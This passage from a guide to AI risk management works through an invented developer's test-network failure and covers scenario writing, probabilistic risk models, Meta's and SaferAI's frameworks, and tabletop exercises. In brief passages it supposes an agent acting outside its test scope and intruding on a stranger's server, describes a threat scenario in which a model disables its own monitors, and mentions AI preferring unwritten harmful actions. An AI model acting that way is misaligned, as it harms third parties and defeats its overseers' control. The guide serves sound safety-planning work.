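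Efforts to apply these methods to advanced AI are recent. In a 2023 review, Koessler and Schuett recommended the fishbone diagram, in which analysts draw the possible causes of an event as the bones of a fish. Ziosi and colleagues report that Koessler and Schuett thought it useful where uncertainty is high but unsuited to risks with complicated feedback, such as competition between developers. They also recommended standard lists of AI risks to reduce blind spots, but warned that such lists take a long time to develop and can look more complete than they are. Databases of past incidents have a similar flaw because much of their content comes from voluntary reports, so they may contain what attracted attention rather than what was most likely or most harmful.

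### From a list of failures to a story

A row in a what-if table describes only one failure. To turn it into a scenario, the analyst has to build a chain of events, which can be done from either end.

Working forward, Larkfield starts with the live connection and keeps asking what happens next. Does the agent come across a poorly protected machine? If it does, does anyone get an alert, and can that person stop the test? Each answer opens a branch, and most branches end harmlessly.

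When the group works backward, it starts with a harm, such as a small bookkeeping firm being unable to open its clients' accounts for a whole weekend. This could happen only if the agent could change files, nobody stopped it, and the firm couldn't reach anyone at Larkfield. The group didn't ask about the firm in the what-if session because it had drawn its boundary at the edge of the test network. Working backward reveals this gap, so the group needs to go back and ask what happens if a stranger tries to report the intrusion.

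The forward pass depends on a good list of hazards and the backward pass on a good list of harms, so a developer that uses only one is limited by whatever that list leaves out. Developers seem to favour the backward direction. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, starts from catastrophic outcomes and looks for causal pathways that could lead to them.

For loss of control, however, Meta writes scenarios about losing a few key controls, such as its ability to monitor a model in operation, rather than trying to list every disaster that might follow. It found that many of the pathways have to pass through the failure of these same controls. This approach saves work and is sensible, provided the list of controls is right. At Larkfield, most of the bad branches pass through the late alarm, so it is an obvious subject for the first scenario.

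### Choosing which scenarios to write

Even a small test can go wrong in too many ways to write a scenario for each. Analysts usually filter failure modes first by severity, which should include whether the harm can be undone. They then filter by plausibility, which here means only that every step in the chain of events has an explanation. Requiring a scenario to be likely would exclude the rare, high-impact failures that the exercise is meant to examine.

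Coverage is harder, since several severe and plausible scenarios may be versions of the same story. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis to deal with this in its work on the future of advanced AI. It collected 25 factors and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible, such as whether AI can automate AI research and whether one developer has a clear lead. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives $2^9 = 512$ combinations. Then it discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

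The Centre describes four exclusions. One rules out an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, which somebody could reasonably dispute. Together the four would leave 210 of the 512 combinations, so the Centre must have relied heavily on further judgement to narrow the set. Another exclusion leaves out futures in which powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a fair choice for planning, but it means the number of bad futures in the set does not indicate how likely such futures are.

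Larkfield can do the same thing on a sheet of paper with four questions. Is there a live connection? Are another client's machines on the network? Is the alarm late? Is the engineer unable to stop the test? That makes 16 combinations. In four of them the agent has no route to anybody else's machine, which leaves 12. Most of these fall under three stories:

- the agent reaches the internet and nobody notices until Monday
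- the agent reaches another client's machines without ever touching the internet
- the engineer sees the alarm in time but can't stop the test

A group that thought only about escape to the internet could easily have missed the story about the other client. Larkfield should also keep the four discarded combinations on file, because there may be more than two routes out.

The British government's scenarios for AI in 2030 also used morphological analysis, according to the Centre. Ziosi and colleagues describe them as ranging from gradual adoption to global catastrophe. Scenarios on this scale can help a developer question its background assumptions, such as how many people will soon have access to similar agents. They are of little use for checking operational details, such as who would answer the phone at Larkfield on a Saturday. Ziosi and colleagues add that such exercises are very uncertain,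 partly because developers often assess models early, while many harms appear only after other companies have built products on them.

The Centre settled on about ten scenarios, partly to avoid overwhelming its readers. A more useful rule for a developer might be to stop when the next scenario wouldn't change any safeguard, test or plan. Larkfield's second and third stories are worth including under this rule, because one shows the need to inspect the contractor's equipment and the other the need for a stop button. A fourth story in which the agent reaches a dentist's server instead of a bookkeeper's probably wouldn't change anything.

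### A weak scenario and a repair

The commonest fault in a written scenario is probably vagueness. Here is an invented example that a busy team could produce in five minutes:

> An advanced agent escapes its test environment because of inadequate security and causes serious harm to third parties. Larkfield's robust monitoring would detect the escape and staff would respond promptly.

Nobody could show this to be wrong. It doesn't identify the failure, the third parties or the staff, and "promptly" could mean a minute or a week. It also assumes that the monitoring works, which is the thing in question. A repaired version might read:

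> On Friday afternoon the contractor rebuilds the test network from another client's settings, which include a live internet connection. Larkfield's engineer sees the contractor's written confirmation of isolation and doesn't check further. The test starts at 18:00. At 19:10 an agent enters a bookkeeping firm's server, which resembles its practice target, and changes files there. An alert goes out at 19:12 in a summary email that staff don't read until Monday morning. On Saturday the firm can't open its clients' accounts and finds no emergency contact for Larkfield. Staff stop the test at 09:40 on Monday, 62 and a half hours after the agent entered the server. An isolation check before the run would prevent the intrusion. An alert to the on-call phone would shorten it, but only if the engineer can stop the test without the contractor. The warning signs are any outgoing traffic during set-up,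 a network rebuilt on the day of a test, or an alert that nobody has opened within an hour. The scenario depends on two assumptions that need checking, that the contractor reuses settings between clients and that the agent's permissions let it change files outside the test.

The trigger is now a specific event, and someone can check each safeguard. Staff could notice the warning signs on an ordinary Friday, before any intrusion. The contractor can also reply that it never reuses settings. Larkfield should then ask for proof and look for another way the connection could have stayed open.

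A good scenario makes clear that the reused settings and the unread email matter more than the bookkeeping firm or the exact minute of the intrusion. Otherwise a meeting can get stuck on incidental details, such as whether bookkeepers have servers. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* lists among the drawbacks of concrete scenarios that readers can't tell which details the argument depends on or how confident the writer is in each of them. The project, which also wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, suggests addressing this with notes and supplementary material.

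Its main proposal is to test policies by trying to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better. The attempt may reveal that a policy is only an appeal to nice values, rests on a bad analogy or fails to address the main problem. In one example from its own work, the project team wanted a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, then realised that much of the technology for verifying such a pause did not exist. The team added a crash programme to the earlier part of the story to develop that technology, and also changed its actual policy priorities.

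The same test works on a safeguard. Larkfield could apply it to the on-call phone by writing a story in which a call to the engineer prevents the weekend's failure. Her phone rings at 19:12. She then has to know that the alert is serious, get to a computer, have permission to stop a test that someone senior wanted by Monday, and have a way of stopping it. If the writer needs luck to get her through those steps, the phone is a weak safeguard.

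Another check in the project is whether everyone in the story is following their incentives. Suppose the contractor pays a penalty for every hour of delay. It then has a good reason to confirm the isolation without checking, which makes the written confirmation even less reliable than it seemed. A reader objected under the post that political leaders often act on ego or whim, so a theory of rational actors can mislead. Technicians working late on a Friday can also act against their incentives because they are tired, and a scenario writer should allow for this.

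A plausible story in which a safeguard works is not enough evidence for the safeguard, and the project accepts that the same is true of policies. In its view, the biggest danger may be attachment to one scenario, since even a best guess about the future might not be very likely. That is a reason to check whether each of Larkfield's fixes would also help in the other two stories. The stop button would help in all three, but a check for internet access would not help the other client.

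### What developers publish

Most developers say publicly that they do some version of this, which they call threat modelling, a term from computer security. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as a systematic search for ways in which hostile actors might use advanced AI to cause severe harm. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to state what tools, skills and resources an attack needs and how capable the attacker is, from a novice to a well-organised hacking group. It also suggests studying precedents such as the NotPetya attack and the Morris worm to find the worst cases.

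Larkfield's scenario has no hostile actor, so a search organised around attackers could miss it. Searching through precedents might work better. The Morris worm, for example, was by its author's account an experiment that spread much further than he had intended.

Meta publishes more about its scenarios than most. It holds workshops with experts, including outsiders where relevant, to identify new catastrophic outcomes or new routes to them, which it calls threat scenarios. It then designs tests of whether a model could contribute to each scenario. An outcome has to meet four criteria:

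- someone can identify a causal pathway and a scenario that Meta can simulate
- the harm would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible
- nobody could achieve the outcome in the same way today without general-purpose AI
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy

These criteria keep the list short and testable, but they exclude some failures. An intrusion into one bookkeeping firm's server would fail at least two of them, because the damage is small and people already break into badly protected servers. Meta says it handles serious harms outside the criteria through other processes. The requirement that Meta be able to simulate a scenario is more worrying for rare failures, because some of the worst may be ones that nobody knows how to simulate. Meta does separately list some loss-of-control risks that it needs more research to measure, and it admits that it can't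 claim to have anticipated every scenario.

Meta's current framework contains about a dozen threat scenarios. In one, AI development speeds up until new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. In another, a model disables the systems that monitor it. Each scenario includes examples of the capabilities it would require. Meta leaves out the detailed steps, saying it is still working out how to balance transparency and security. The omission is understandable for biological weapons, but it prevents outsiders from checking the reasoning behind the scenarios.

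The wording of these scenarios affects which models they cover. In the earlier version, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), one cyberattack scenario involved breaking into a fully patched corporate network with the best available protection. The new version requires only security that is typical for that kind of network. A model that could break into an ordinary company but not a very well-defended one would have fallen outside the old scenario, but could fall within the new one if the damage were large enough.

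Meta's old framework covered only misuse by people, and its test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* criticised it for leaving out the risks of agents and for the unclear word "uniquely". The new version, which Meta announced on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, adds loss of control. Its test is generally whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, although "uniquely" remains in part of the definition of the highest risk level. Staff had to stop development at that level under the old framework, but can now continue if the risks stay within acceptable levels.

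Meta's risk reports give the results of applying the scenarios to particular models. According to the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would materially contribute to some of the threat scenarios, so it rated the model "high risk". After checking the safeguards, it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". To judge that decision, a reader would need to know which step of which scenario each safeguard blocks.

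*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed outside assessment. It graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For risk modelling, which includes scenarios, Meta scored highest with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. The other ten scored between 4% and 29%. xAI's high score was largely due to its setting out five concrete steps in the development of a biological or chemical weapon. No company published estimates of probability and severity for its risk models, and none committed to using the results of adversarial testing to update them.

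Every company scored 10% or less on finding kinds of risk that nobody had identified before. Meta's 2025 framework already promised periodic workshops to identify new catastrophic outcomes, so its score looks a little harsh. But Meta named no method and said the format might vary, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a workshop would be a careful SWIFT session or an hour of conversation.

These grades have limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed Meta's old framework and a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. They looked only at what the frameworks promised, so the grades don't measure the quality of a company's private scenarios or workshops. They also deliberately chose a demanding standard, and SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, to write its framework. Other graders rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% overall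 and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch, which counts more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Low scores for published detail would matter less if somebody outside the companies checked the unpublished scenarios. Among the twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues single out Anthropic's for mentioning independent validation of threat models, but only for the security of the model itself. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and pay less attention to how people set it up and connect it to other systems, which is where all four of Larkfield's failures were.

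## Estimating how likely and how costly a scenario is

The EU Code requires developers to estimate a risk's probability and severity. To do this, a developer needs a risk model, which breaks a scenario into steps leading from a source of danger to a harm and gives each step an estimated probability or size. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of them at SaferAI, define risk in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* as Kaplan and Garrick did in 1981, by what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They argue that estimates without scenarios give an incomplete picture, and that real trade-offs require estimates as well as scenarios. They treat a benchmark score as an input to a risk model, not a result, because it measures what an AI model can do but not who uses it, against whom, or with what effect.

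### From a scenario to a number

Take Larkfield, the invented developer, again. It now runs 400 test campaigns a year, where a campaign is a batch of test runs on one network that a contractor has built. All of its figures here are invented too. To estimate how often an agent causes a stranger a serious loss, an analyst splits the weekend scenario into four steps:

| Step | Estimate | Expected number a year |
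|---|---|---|
| The network has a live internet connection | 1% of 400 campaigns | 4 |
| The agent acts outside the scope of the test | 10% of those | 0.4 |
| Nobody notices in time to stop it | 50% of those | 0.2 |
| The intrusion causes a serious loss | 20% of those | 0.04 |

The last line is the product of everything above it:

$$400 \times 0.01 \times 0.10 \times 0.50 \times 0.20 = 0.04.$$

That is one serious loss every 25 years on average. If each loss costs €2 million, the expected cost is €80,000 a year.

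Every percentage after the first is conditional, meaning it applies only to cases where the earlier steps have happened. It's easy to use an overall rate instead by mistake. Suppose Larkfield's staff miss 10% of all alerts, but the contractor mostly miswires networks when rushing to finish on a Friday, so the alerts tend to come at the weekend, when staff miss half of them. The right figure for the third step is then 50%. An analyst who used 10% would get an answer five times too low, even though 10% is the correct overall rate.

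Larkfield can't be sure that the agent leaves the scope of the test in exactly 10% of cases, so the analyst also has to account for uncertainty in the inputs. Suppose that the 1%, the 10% and the 20% could each be twice as high or half as high, with equal probability. Of the eight equally likely combinations, one gives 0.32 losses a year, three give 0.08, three give 0.02 and one gives 0.005. Their average is about 0.078, nearly twice the original estimate. Multiplying the middle guesses gave too low a figure because doubling an input adds more than halving it subtracts.

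When there are more inputs and each can take many values, analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of answers instead of a single one.

Averaging the eight combinations also assumes that errors in the three inputs are independent. But an analyst who underestimates the agent in general might guess too low on all three. If the guesses are always wrong in the same direction, only the two extreme combinations remain, and the average rises to about 0.16.

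*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full procedure for this kind of work. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it draws on practice in nuclear power and aviation. Assessors go through aspects of the AI system to find hazards, sampling from the possible hazards because there are too many to cover. They then follow causal chains forward and backward, as Larkfield's group did when it wrote its scenarios. The procedure also includes tools for managing uncertainty and guidance on documenting their reasoning. A workbook takes assessors through the whole procedure.

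The documentation may be the most useful part for a regulator. Next to Larkfield's 10%, an assessor would have to write whether the number comes from forty trials on a mock network or from an informal conversation. An estimate from a conversation still isn't a measurement, but an official who reads the workbook will know to ask about it.

### One mistake, a hundred campaigns

In the calculation so far, each campaign has an independent 1% chance of being on a miswired network. Suppose instead that the contractor builds 100 of the 400 networks from one template and never miswires the other 300. Each year the template has a 4% chance of containing an error, and if it does, all 100 networks have a live connection. The average number of exposed campaigns is still $0.04 \times 100 = 4$. The other percentages haven't changed, so the expected number of serious losses is still 0.04 a year.

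What changes is how the losses bunch together. When errors are separate, each campaign has a probability of $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ of ending in a serious loss, where the second 0.01 is the product of the last three steps. To find the probability of two or more losses in a year, the analyst starts from 1 and subtracts the probability of no loss and the probability of exactly one:

$$1 - 0.9999^{400} - 400 \times 0.0001 \times 0.9999^{399} \approx 0.0008.$$

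With the shared template, losses can happen only in a year when the template is wrong. In such a year, each of the 100 exposed campaigns has a 1% chance of ending in a loss:

$$0.04 \times \left(1 - 0.99^{100} - 100 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{99}\right) \approx 0.04 \times 0.264 \approx 0.0106.$$

| | Separate errors | Shared template |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses a year | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chance of a year with no loss | 96.1% | 97.5% |
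| Chance of two or more losses | 0.08% | 1.06% |
| Chance of three or more losses | 0.001% | 0.32% |

A year with two or more losses is more than 13 times as likely with the shared template, and a year with three or more is about 300 times as likely. If Larkfield can pay for one €2 million loss but not for two, it should expect a ruinous year about once in 95 years with the template and once in 1,300 without it. An analyst who reports only the average would miss this difference. Years without any loss are also slightly more common with the template, so Larkfield's record would, if anything, look better under the more dangerous arrangement.

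Other steps can fail together. For example, the alerts for all 100 campaigns might be in one summary email that staff could overlook. If there is a 50% chance that staff miss all the alerts and a 50% chance that they miss none, the expected number of losses remains 0.04, but the chance of three or more roughly doubles to 0.65%.

Dependence also affects which safeguards look worth paying for. Larkfield could split the 100 campaigns between two contractors that use separate templates, each with a 4% chance of an error. The average would stay the same, so judged by the average alone, the second contractor is a waste of money. But the chance of two or more losses would fall from 1.06% to about 0.73%.

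Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. An official can ask a developer which single mistake would put many tests at risk at once.

### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

The most detailed public attempt to do this with real data and real experts concerns people who use AI to carry out cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, following a general method that they describe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model is a product of four factors:

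$$\text{annual harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

The result is in dollars. At one end of the range of scenarios, an amateur uses phishing to divert a company's invoice payments; at the other, a leading state's hackers steal missile designs. To choose the scenarios, the team combined types of attacker, target and method, then favoured combinations that were historically common, realistic and different from one another. It also kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help the attacker noticeably, so the results don't cover attacks in which it expected AI to help little.

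To estimate the probability of success, the team split each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what hackers do. The catalogue has 14 categories, such as getting into a network, moving around inside it and copying data out. The attacker has to succeed at every step in the scenario, so experts estimated the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one, and the team multiplied these estimates. Considering only the previous step is enough if nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. Each step either succeeds or fails, so an attacker who gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one who leaves none.

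The team first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents and other published data. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI able to solve certain problems from two benchmarks with 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking competition puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities. A typical question would be how many ransomware gangs would exist if an AI could solve a particular puzzle.

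No data set contains the answer, so the team had to rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting people's judgements. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine models, in which a gang attacks a small company with ransomware (software that locks up a victim's files until it pays). The model has ten factors, and the team chose five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, so each expert made 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. People with strong forecasting records then facilitated an online workshop where the experts compared their reasoning, after which each expert made a second round of estimates alone. Murray and colleagues chose this format to limit some of the biases that distort people's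 judgements of probability.

Such a study takes weeks or months, so the team didn't repeat it for the other eight models. Instead, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

The final step was a Monte Carlo simulation in which each run took all its inputs from a single expert, so that a pessimist's numbers stayed together. Guesses that are wrong in the same direction make extreme outcomes more likely, and this method deals with that problem, which came up at Larkfield.

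In seven of the nine risk models, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI available in autumn 2025 than without AI. The phishing model showed the largest increase. The best systems at that time solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks, so the estimates for "current" AI are already out of date. The estimates rose again for an AI that could solve even the hardest tasks. No single factor explained the increases across the models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. The team had selected scenarios in which it expected AI to make a difference, which makes an increase in seven of the nine less surprising.

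In the other two models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time would get in the way of highly skilled attackers, which is at least possible. But they also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, and that alone can lower an average. For quantities such as damage, the team calculated the average as

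$$\text{mean} = \frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{best guess} + \text{highest}}{6}.$$

Suppose an estimator gives a scenario's harm a low estimate of 1, a best guess of 2 and a high estimate of 15. If the best guess has four times the weight of each of the other two values, the mean is 4. If the estimator then lowers the high estimate to 3, the mean falls to 2, so the estimate of expected harm halves even though the best guess is unchanged.

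The ransomware model is the only one that allows a comparison between human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. There is no true value to check against, so nobody can say which group was closer. The humans weren't entirely reliable either. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline they were supposed to start from, and another gave identical answers for easy and difficult tasks.

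Eight of the nine models depend on an estimator that gave much lower figures than people did in the only case where the two could be compared. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the totals may be systematically too low and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences deserve priority.

The gaps are larger for rare, high-impact failures. The experts gave ranges around an average, and most people have little intuition for how likely an extreme loss is. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling extremes separately and telling decision-makers the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount, which is the kind of figure that revealed the weakness in Larkfield's template. The method doesn't cover entirely new types of attack because there is no past rate to start from.

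The models also leave out improvements in defence, and they assume that attackers can get past the developer's safeguards. Murray and colleagues criticise the usual practice of setting capability thresholds partly because it doesn't measure how much safeguards reduce risk, but their own models don't measure this either. They describe a remedy, which is to add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. A developer that wanted to use the models to justify a release would have to estimate that factor itself and persuade the regulator to accept it.

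The shortage of qualified experts is one reason for developers to pool what they know, and the EU Code lets them do so for one kind of estimate. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must state in its safety framework when it expects to have a model above the highest risk tier that its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can take into account forecasts and surveys produced with other developers. Such a forecast estimates when a capability will arrive, not the chance of harm. It could supply the first input of a risk model like SaferAI's, the AI's level of skill, but the other inputs would still have to be estimated.

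Pooling forecasts removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. If five developers all trust the same misleading benchmark, averaging their forecasts does little to correct the resulting error.

### Separate teams for writing and pricing

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) begins with harms that can't be estimated from past rates, and compares AI with medicine to explain them. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it leads to, so the open question is how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, nobody has yet thought of some of the harms, so analysts can't assign them probabilities.

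The paper sorts possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not seen, and those no one has imagined. Each new scenario moves an event from the third class to the second. An analyst who uses only observed events is prone to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

Carpenter and colleagues take their model from terrorism insurance. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, American insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never taken place. One request for these estimates, known as a data call, describes a car bomb that goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers have to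 estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. This detail lets an insurer look up which buildings it covers in that area.

For AI, one group would write scenarios of this kind, and a separate group of underwriters (the people at an insurer who assess and price risks) would put numbers on them. The process goes in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed scenario.
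2. The underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost if it happened.
3. The agency combines their figures with estimates for catastrophes that have actually occurred.
4. It publishes the scenario and the new total, then starts on the next scenario.

The terrorism data call is a precedent for estimating cost but not likelihood. Insurers report mainly losses, and the scenario includes no probability. They can estimate the cost of a bomb in Atlanta partly from policies and property values, but they have nothing comparable for estimating how often an AI agent will do something unprecedented. Estimating likelihood is therefore both the new part of the proposal and the harder one.

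To add up the losses, Carpenter and colleagues use a standard formula from insurance, the compound Poisson process:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i.$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of catastrophes up to time $t$, and $Z_i$ is the loss from the $i$-th. Catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate $\lambda$, and the losses all come from the same distribution, with an average of $\xi$. The expected loss per year is $\lambda\xi$. For Larkfield, 0.04 losses a year at €2 million each again gives €80,000.

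The formula also gives the variance of a year's total, which is $\lambda(\sigma^2 + \xi^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single loss. (One version of this formula in the paper lacks the square on $\xi$, but the later ones have it.) When every loss is exactly €2 million, the standard deviation of Larkfield's annual total is €400,000, five times the expected cost. If instead nine losses in ten are €1 million and the tenth is €11 million, the average loss is still €2 million, but the standard deviation rises to about €720,000.

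A Poisson process assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely. Larkfield's template breaks this assumption if the analyst counts each loss as a separate event. The analyst can fix the model by treating the template error as the event and counting everything that follows from it as one loss, but only after somebody has noticed the template. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real catastrophes often cluster or trigger one another, but they think their main conclusion still holds and that analysts can modify the mathematics.

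That conclusion compares an organisation that writes scenarios with one that doesn't. Say that the second organisation would still happen to notice a given imagined risk with probability $\pi$. Its estimate of the expected loss then falls short, on average, by

$$(1 - \pi)\lambda\xi.$$

If $\pi$ is 25% and the risk is Larkfield's, the shortfall is €60,000 a year. Carpenter and colleagues also show that, if the second organisation gradually gets better at noticing such risks, scenario writing brings the largest advantage in the early rounds. An organisation should continue writing scenarios as long as another round is worth more than it costs. If there are always new kinds of catastrophe to imagine, it might never have reason to stop.

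The proof measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. Suppose the underwriters put the expected loss at €80,000 but the true figure is €8,000. The organisation that wrote no scenarios, with an average estimate of €20,000, would be much closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' estimates of loss, but assume that these average out to zero. A sceptic would mainly want to know whether that assumption holds.

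The paper considers the risk that fear will inflate an estimate so much that a regulator blocks a technology without good reason. Separating the teams is meant to prevent this, since underwriters who didn't write a story can more easily call it wildly improbable. This seems sensible, because someone at Larkfield who has spent a week describing the bookkeeping firm's ruined weekend is the wrong person to judge how likely it is. But the calculations are based on the assumption that the underwriters are skilled, and the paper reports no trial of the process, though it proposes trying it to find out whether the idea has any value.

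Publishing the scenarios creates another difficulty, because criminals could learn from them and an AI system with aims of its own might then prefer harmful actions that nobody had written about. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would mean sharing less with other people estimating the same risks.

### False precision

A figure such as 1.06% looks like a measurement even when it is partly based on guesses. Carpenter and colleagues concede much of this objection when they write that probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning" if nobody can list the possible outcomes. Their own process adds outcomes to the list but can't complete it. The precedent from banking is also somewhat discouraging, because regulators eventually stopped using banks' own models to set capital for rare operational losses.

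Small adjustments can also add up to a large one. If Larkfield reduced each of its four percentages by a third, the expected number of losses would fall by 80%, from 0.04 to about 0.008. No single change would look outrageous to an official, and the people making the changes might believe each one was justified.

Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers help experts find out exactly where they disagree. Two engineers at Larkfield might both call the risk "low", then discover when they give figures that one thinks the agent goes out of scope in 2% of cases and the other in 40%. They could then build a mock network and test the agent on it. This is a good reply for steps that can be tested, though a run of trials without a failure gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. It is weaker for a step such as estimating how many criminals a future AI would attract, where experts may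 still disagree after giving figures.

Another reply is that comparisons can hold even when the inputs are wrong, which is true as long as the model has the right steps. Even if Larkfield's 0.04 is wrong by a factor of ten, halving the share of missed alerts would still halve it. But the shared template was an error in the model's structure, and estimating the four percentages more carefully would not have revealed it.

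Touzet and colleagues' point about trade-offs is harder to dismiss, because a manager who approves the weekend test accepts some chance of harm whether or not anyone writes it down. That is a reason to make the judgement explicit, but it doesn't show that any particular number is good. Giving a range of 0.005 to 0.32 losses a year may be more honest than giving a single figure of 0.04.

Categories are a possible compromise. Britain's National Risk Register, an example cited by Touzet and colleagues, places each risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. The grid avoids unjustified precision, but if Larkfield used its average to choose a square, both versions of the contractor's mistake would fall in the same one. A regulator would learn more from rough figures for both the average and the chance of a loss too large for the developer to absorb.

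Some decisions don't need a probability. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine risk estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. They think such guarantees are difficult to give for current AI models, because even the developers can't fully explain how the models work. A test network is simpler, and Larkfield's isolation check before every run would make sense whether the contractor gets the isolation wrong once in a hundred times or once in ten thousand.

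## Running a tabletop exercise with officials

Larkfield's estimates cover whether somebody notices an intrusion in time, but not what happens in the hour after that. Staff would spend part of that hour on the phone to officials they had never met. A tabletop exercise lets the two sides have that conversation in advance, about a fictional crisis. It takes an afternoon, plus some weeks of preparation.

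### Purpose and players

In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Howard Foard, who runs exercises at the technology company Booz Allen, says he asks every client why they want one. Clients with a good answer name a weakness, such as the lack of a strong crisis communications plan. Brian Donohue, a security researcher in the same article, thinks most people run an exercise because they heard it was a good idea, and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with nothing to measure.

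Larkfield wants to know whether it and the national cybersecurity agency could stop a runaway test and warn the victim on a Saturday. CYGNVS, which sells a platform for handling incidents, recommends setting the criteria for success beforehand. Larkfield therefore writes down that the agent must be cut off within an hour of the first call and that the victim must have an explanation within two hours. If it chose the limits afterwards, it would be tempted to choose ones it had met. An open-ended exercise with no pass mark suits problems that nobody has a plan for, but it can't show that a company is ready.

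Larkfield also has to decide which officials to invite. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of an expert discussion held in London in December 2025, observes that government AI safety institutes have the most technical expertise but can't enforce anything, while regulators with enforcement powers lack the expertise to use them well. It adds that a punitive regulator discourages companies from disclosing incidents. Larkfield's lawyer would probably invite only the cybersecurity agency, since people talk more freely when nobody present can fine them. But in a real incident the regulator would soon call too, and staff need to practice for that call. Larkfield could hold one exercise with the agency and a second with both the agency and the regulator, after agreeing in writing what the regulator may do with anything it hears. The regulator probably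 can't promise to ignore a serious breach of the law, and the agreement should say so.

Organisers also have to decide how senior the players should be. Suppose only Larkfield's head of research can stop a test that an important customer is waiting for. If she attends, everyone learns what she would do. But finding a date when she is free may delay the exercise for months, and junior staff tend to wait for the boss to speak. Her deputy is easier to book and more likely to be on duty at a weekend, though he can only guess what she would approve. One solution is for the deputy to play while she stays near a phone, so that he has to find her and explain the problem in two minutes. The agency should likewise send an officer who works weekends.

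The contractor's technician should come too. According to The Future Society, confidentiality clauses typically stop the companies that build and deploy AI systems from seeing each other's data. If a similar clause stops Larkfield from seeing the contractor's logs, it's better to find out during an exercise.

### The timeline and the control team

Larkfield already has a written scenario in which an agent enters a bookkeeping firm's server on a Friday evening. The organisers turn it into a timetable of news items, called injects. CYGNVS recommends including tool failures, so the organisers assume that the new alert to the on-call phone fails.

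| Saturday | News | Who hears it | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:20 | A bookkeeper can't open her clients' accounts and has found Larkfield's name in her server's log | The agency's duty officer | Whom to call at Larkfield |
| 10:05 | An alert from Friday evening turns up unread | Larkfield's engineer | Whether to stop the test before she knows more |
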